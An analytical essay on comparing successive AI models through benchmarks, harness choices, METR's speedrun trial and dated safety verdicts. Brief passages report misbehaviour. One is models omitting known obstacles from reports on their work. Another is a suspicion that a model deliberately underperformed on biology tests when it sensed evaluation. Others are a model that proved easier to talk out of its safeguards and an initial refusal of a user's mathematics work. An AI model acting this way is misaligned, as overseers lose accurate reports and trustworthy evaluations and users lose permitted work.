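4. Look at each kind of task separately before taking an average.
5. State the gap in points, in months and in the cost of a finished task.

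Launch announcements rarely help in choosing which tasks to compare models on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games without instructions) and 100% on ExploitBench (exploiting security flaws). No successor can beat any of these by more than two points. Very low scores are just as uninformative. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, a difference that is almost no help in judging which model is better at anything else.

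### Looking back 13 and 17 months

GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on the ECI, 17 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, and 22 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 17 months earlier. Both gaps amount to between 15 and 16 points a year.

With a slope of 0.1, the index formula gives these scores for the older models on benchmarks where GPT-6 Astra does very well, fairly well or badly:

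| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78% | 68% |
| 80% | 42% | 31% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 3% |

The older models could already do most of the work in the top row and were worth using for it. GPT-5 completed half of METR's tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, and in the spring of 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro could write working programs and answer questions about very long documents. In the third row, GPT-5 fails more than five times in six on work that Astra completes half the time, so few people would bother to delegate that work to GPT-5.

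If the top score keeps rising at the same rate, a model 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra will appear around December 2027 and one 22 points above it around April 2028. On tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra now completes half the time, those models would succeed 85% to 90% of the time.

Even with a gap of that size, the later model would still fail more than 80% of the time on work where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 2% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would also remain as good as it is now at what it does today.

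### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The most recent pair of models from one developer is a harder case because they came out only 75 days apart. The first three rows below come from OpenAI, and the last two are ARC Prize's results. The ARC Prize results for the newer model are taken from thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Kind of work | Change in score | Cost compared with GPT-6 Astra |
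|---|---|---|
| Multistep professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | +5.2 points | Less than a third |
| Scientific work at a command line (Terminal-Bench-Science) | +9 points | Less than a third |
| Long projects in consulting, finance and design (GDPval v2) | +6.2 points | About 62%, counting output only |
| Puzzle games, neutral harness | 62.7% to 70.3% | 93% |
| Puzzle games, harness suited to the model | 99.9% to 100% | 22% |

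(The 62% combines two figures from OpenAI: 22% fewer output tokens and a 20% lower price for each.)

The test in the last row is saturated, but the two models still differ in cost, which fell from about $18,800 to $4,100. The gap in months depends on which models are compared. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half months after its predecessor, but according to thezvi it only matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days before Astra.

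If OpenAI's numbers hold up, a company that pays for professional work by the task has a good reason to switch. The comparison with Fable is less reliable because the reasoning settings didn't match. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on this benchmark. If OpenAI used the same measure in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.5% and Fable scored 59% on its 113 tasks. Full marks on the nine tasks missing from Fable's result would raise its score to 62%, which would more than halve the gap but still leave it behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

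An average score can hide most of what changed between two models. When GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in September, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the same as the older model, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But its rate of invented answers on a knowledge benchmark fell from 92% to 51%, and it got worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. Business Standard reports that its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, while the time per task dropped from 75 minutes to about 40.

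The day after that launch, Artificial Analysis moved its index to a version with harder tasks. Gemini 4 Neon also scored 61 in November, but on a later version, so the two scores aren't equivalent.

### When the successor is worse

GPT-6.2 Astra is also an example of a successor that got worse in some respects. In its safety report on the model, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that both 6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found them easier to talk out of their safeguards and, in response, adjusted what they refuse. These are the best-supported regressions, because a developer has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

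Users mostly complain about other things. The company Every, whose team of 30 tries new models on its own work before release, called Astra 6.2 "a real step back for writing" and said the model stopped too soon when building software. No one there who tried it switched to it. thezvi, who was still mainly using Claude Opus 5.5 in December, found that most feedback was negative.

These impressions don't come from blind tests, and they aren't unanimous. OpenAI claims that the model's writing became more direct and specific, and one user quoted by thezvi thinks it writes much more clearly than the leading Claude models. People with hard mathematical problems tend to like it. One says it finished a project they had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. The complaints and the praise can both be right, since a model can be better at mathematics and still be harder to work with.

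The evidence on biology is mixed. OpenAI's high-level tests showed slight declines. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. That would make the declines an artefact of the test, but nothing published so far proves it.

GPT-5.2 had a similar reception in late 2025. OpenAI had promoted it for coding and spreadsheets. A reviewer cited in Futurism's *Regression to Mean* found its tone flatter, its translations worse and its fast mode much weaker on simple questions. Many non-technical users felt that ChatGPT's progress was stalling, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had got the model's writing wrong.

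### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of a harness difference that looks like a generational gain. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses, as described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

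| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning at all, the model did far better than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. (Oddly, a little reasoning was worse than none in the standard harness. A model that doesn't reason in private may put more of its thinking into the notes it can keep.)

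Many outlets, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. About 55 points of that 92-point difference separate the two models in the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

Much of the improvement was real. In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI had tried much the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With a good memory, then, Sol scored about 38% and Astra close to 100%. Those figures come from different sets of games, but Sol had scored higher on the public games, so the gap on the same games would probably be no smaller. Astra scored 55 to 60 points higher than Sol in either kind of harness.

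The July test is the best example of someone mistaking default settings for a model's limits. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages too. With both problems fixed, Sol tripled its score and used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, and recommends its own software as the fix. But the mechanism is easy to understand, and ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with it.

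ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairest way to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future AGI should cope with it. It now publishes both scores, which is the right solution because people choosing a model want to know how it performs with the features they will use, and people comparing two developers need the same conditions for both.

### An older model with newer tools

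Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July with the standard harness. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, ran Opus 5 with their own harness. They report in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that it completed every level.

The harness wrote the game's board and a record of every move to text files. Opus 5 could search those files, write small scripts to test its ideas, and submit a list of moves. It wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. TNW reports that Nvidia also got Opus 5 through every level with a different harness.

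The toolmaker reported the 99.95% itself, and 25 is the number of public games, so the test was probably easier than the official one. The people who set ARC-AGI-3's human baseline had no code to run, so ARC Prize treats results from this kind of setup as the joint performance of a model and its tools. But buyers pay for that joint performance. A buyer who replaced Opus 5 in September because it scored 30% and Astra scored 99.9% would have switched models when a better notebook could have closed most of the gap.

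How much a harness can improve a model's results depends on why the model fails. Opus 5 kept losing track of what it had learned, and software can fix that. No one has yet found a tool that gives good research ideas to a model that lacks them.

### METR's speedrun trial

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on the same eight graphics processors (GPUs). Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The methods can carry over to much larger systems. Muon, a training method from the contest, was used to train the frontier-scale models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, according to a background note by METR (2026).

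METR (2026) gave six models the March 2026 record, a training run of 85.56 seconds, and let each try to beat it. Each attempt had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, which covered both the model and 32 GPUs for its experiments. Because training times vary, METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

That check showed that the apparent progress of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both from August 2025), was all noise. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%, or roughly 1.3 seconds.

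METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes would be acceptable. The maintainer accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, leaving gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer rejected tricks that would be useless in other projects, such as stopping as soon as the model reached the target, and described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

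To compare these gains with human work, METR proposes an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the work involved suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human effort. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. The expenditure horizon depends heavily on this number, as METR's own check shows:

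| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human labor is cheap, GPT-5.5 even comes out ahead. The percentage speedups don't depend on labor costs, so they are the safer way to compare the models. But METR reports only one run per model, so the difference between 1% and 1.5% could be luck. The difference between no gain and some gain is more convincing, because both newer models showed a gain and neither older model did.

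These models still achieved little compared with the estimated $250,000 worth of human labour that had gone into the contest. METR expects a more efficient harness would make the agents cheaper to run but wouldn't raise their best speedup much. METR tested only agents working alone, so the trial didn't measure how much they would help a person.

### What a larger budget changes

METR's result looks very different from the one that Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two months earlier, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human baseline. They competed on a track that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes to only a few parts of the program. They made about 10,000 attempts and used 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, or $21,000 for each model, about twice METR's limit. Neither test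 is wrong, so someone could defensibly conclude from GPT-5.5's results either that AI can beat people at the speedrun or that it barely helps.

A later test on the same kind of task covered 18 models and allowed no internet access. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best result and its result after 24 hours, which here become shares of the gap to the human record:

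| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 28 points in the best results but by only five after a day. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day and finished slightly behind it, with twice as much time. For anyone with only a day to run a model, the one-day ranking is more useful than the final one. A longer run is fair if a model can make good use of the time, but the comparison should state how long each model had.

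Opus 5 was well ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at both points. That fits what The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* suggested in the summer by noting that METR's trial had left out the newest models. Yet Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ideas. The newer models were better at choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results, which is a large improvement in research skill but not yet evidence of original ideas.

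Thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made another big jump on OpenAI's own version of the task, and sees this as a sign of how fast a model can go from unhelpful to very helpful once it is good enough. If so, the summer's 1% gains were the start of a steep rise. But OpenAI's test differs from METR's, so the three results aren't directly comparable.

### Other ways to go wrong

Hindsight makes past progress look inevitable. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, its designers expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than a person. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The designers had considered the games a serious test, though it is now easy to dismiss them as too simple. Anyone who will judge GPT-6.2 Astra in 2028 should write down now what it can't do and which successes by a later model would count as a new kind of ability.

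Hindsight can also be unfair to the older model. METR's trial measured GPT-5 against a record set seven months after its release, by which time AI agents had already contributed improvements of their own. Some that GPT-5 could have found may have been gone. (For people, the cost of a 1% speedup had hardly changed since January 2025, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.)

Starting from an older record would have caused the opposite problem. When METR tried that with a record of about five minutes, it found contamination, because the models' training data included later solutions. Contamination usually favours the successor, which was trained on more recent text. Part of the gap between two generations can then come from the newer model reproducing solutions that people found in the meantime.

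Published scores can also change after a launch. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 announcement and found five changed figures. Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath result went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Companies do correct honest mistakes, and OpenAI says a few points of noise are normal, but someone who copied the 78% figure would have credited Astra with five extra points over Claude Fable 5.1. It is worth recording the date when copying a score.

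Comparing models by score alone can hide a worse deal. GPT-6 Astra matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index but cost 75% more per task at maximum effort. List prices can also mislead subscribers. thezvi cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's $200-a-month plan includes $11,726 worth of Opus 5.5 but $2,460 worth of Fable 5.2. A subscriber who uses the full allowance therefore gives up nearly five dollars' worth of Opus for every dollar's worth of Fable.

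People also excuse a model's faults because they expect the next one to fix them. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Altman acknowledged that the new models needed work to be nice to use and promised to make that a priority in upcoming releases. He may well succeed. But users had complained about GPT-5.2's tone almost a year earlier, and several generations later Every still found that OpenAI's newest model had got worse at writing, so a company that needs good prose now should choose a model that already writes well.

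People make the reverse mistake when they dismiss what a model can do now because a later one will do more. Business Standard reports that during testing, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. If attackers had used those flaws in September, they would have done just as much damage even though GPT-6.2 was coming in November. The same is true of benefits, since a mathematician who finishes a proof with today's model will still have the proof in 2028, even if the model looks clumsy by then.

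### "The worst AI you will ever use"

The best-known saying about successive models is that today's AI is the worst you will ever use. Its origin is hard to establish, but Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, popularised it in his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*. One of his four rules for working with AI is to assume that the saying is true.

It has worked well as a rule for planning. The best score on the ECI keeps rising, and a business that designed its processes around GPT-5's weaknesses in 2025 would have had to redesign them within a year. But it is not always true of the next model a particular person uses. The writers at Every, for example, judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be a worse tool for their purpose.

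They got around this by continuing to use something else. The saying is more or less automatically true for anyone who can always go back to an older model, but developers withdraw models, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also change models without changing the name. One person quoted by thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to do their mathematics at first but became good after an update. An update could just as easily make a model worse, and the user would have no older version to return to.

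Mollick's advice to assume that AI will improve is sensible for planning, but it is careless to install a new model without first trying it on one's own work.

### A verdict needs an expiry date

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR spent the spring checking the argument and published its conclusions in May as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This document predates METR's review of the July models.

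METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it, mainly a survey of 16 employees, inadequate. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as ruling it out.

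Five of the 16 initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them, and most then said they had misread the question or had become more pessimistic about the model. One never answered directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a no.

METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from after the model's release. It had run its own tests, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. This is good evidence, but it takes time to collect. METR started on 6 March and delivered its final text on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a footnote in the review says that the verdict doesn't apply to it. The three-month period in the survey question had also ended by about the time the review appeared.

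So a well-supported answer about Opus 4.6 arrived just as people began asking about Mythos. METR properly named the models it had judged. A reader who remembered only that "METR found the risk very low" would have applied that verdict to Mythos, which METR had expressly excluded.

Better tools can make a verdict out of date, as Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 show, and so can a new model. Even an unchanged model may need a new assessment once someone builds a better harness for it. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, so a verdict that rules out full automation covers only part of the danger.

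A usable verdict on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would specify the version, harness and budget, and state that it expires when the developer deploys a stronger model, when someone gets much better results from the same model, or after three months, whichever comes first. The three-month limit is a judgment, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after only 75 days, so a longer limit would often run past the model's replacement.
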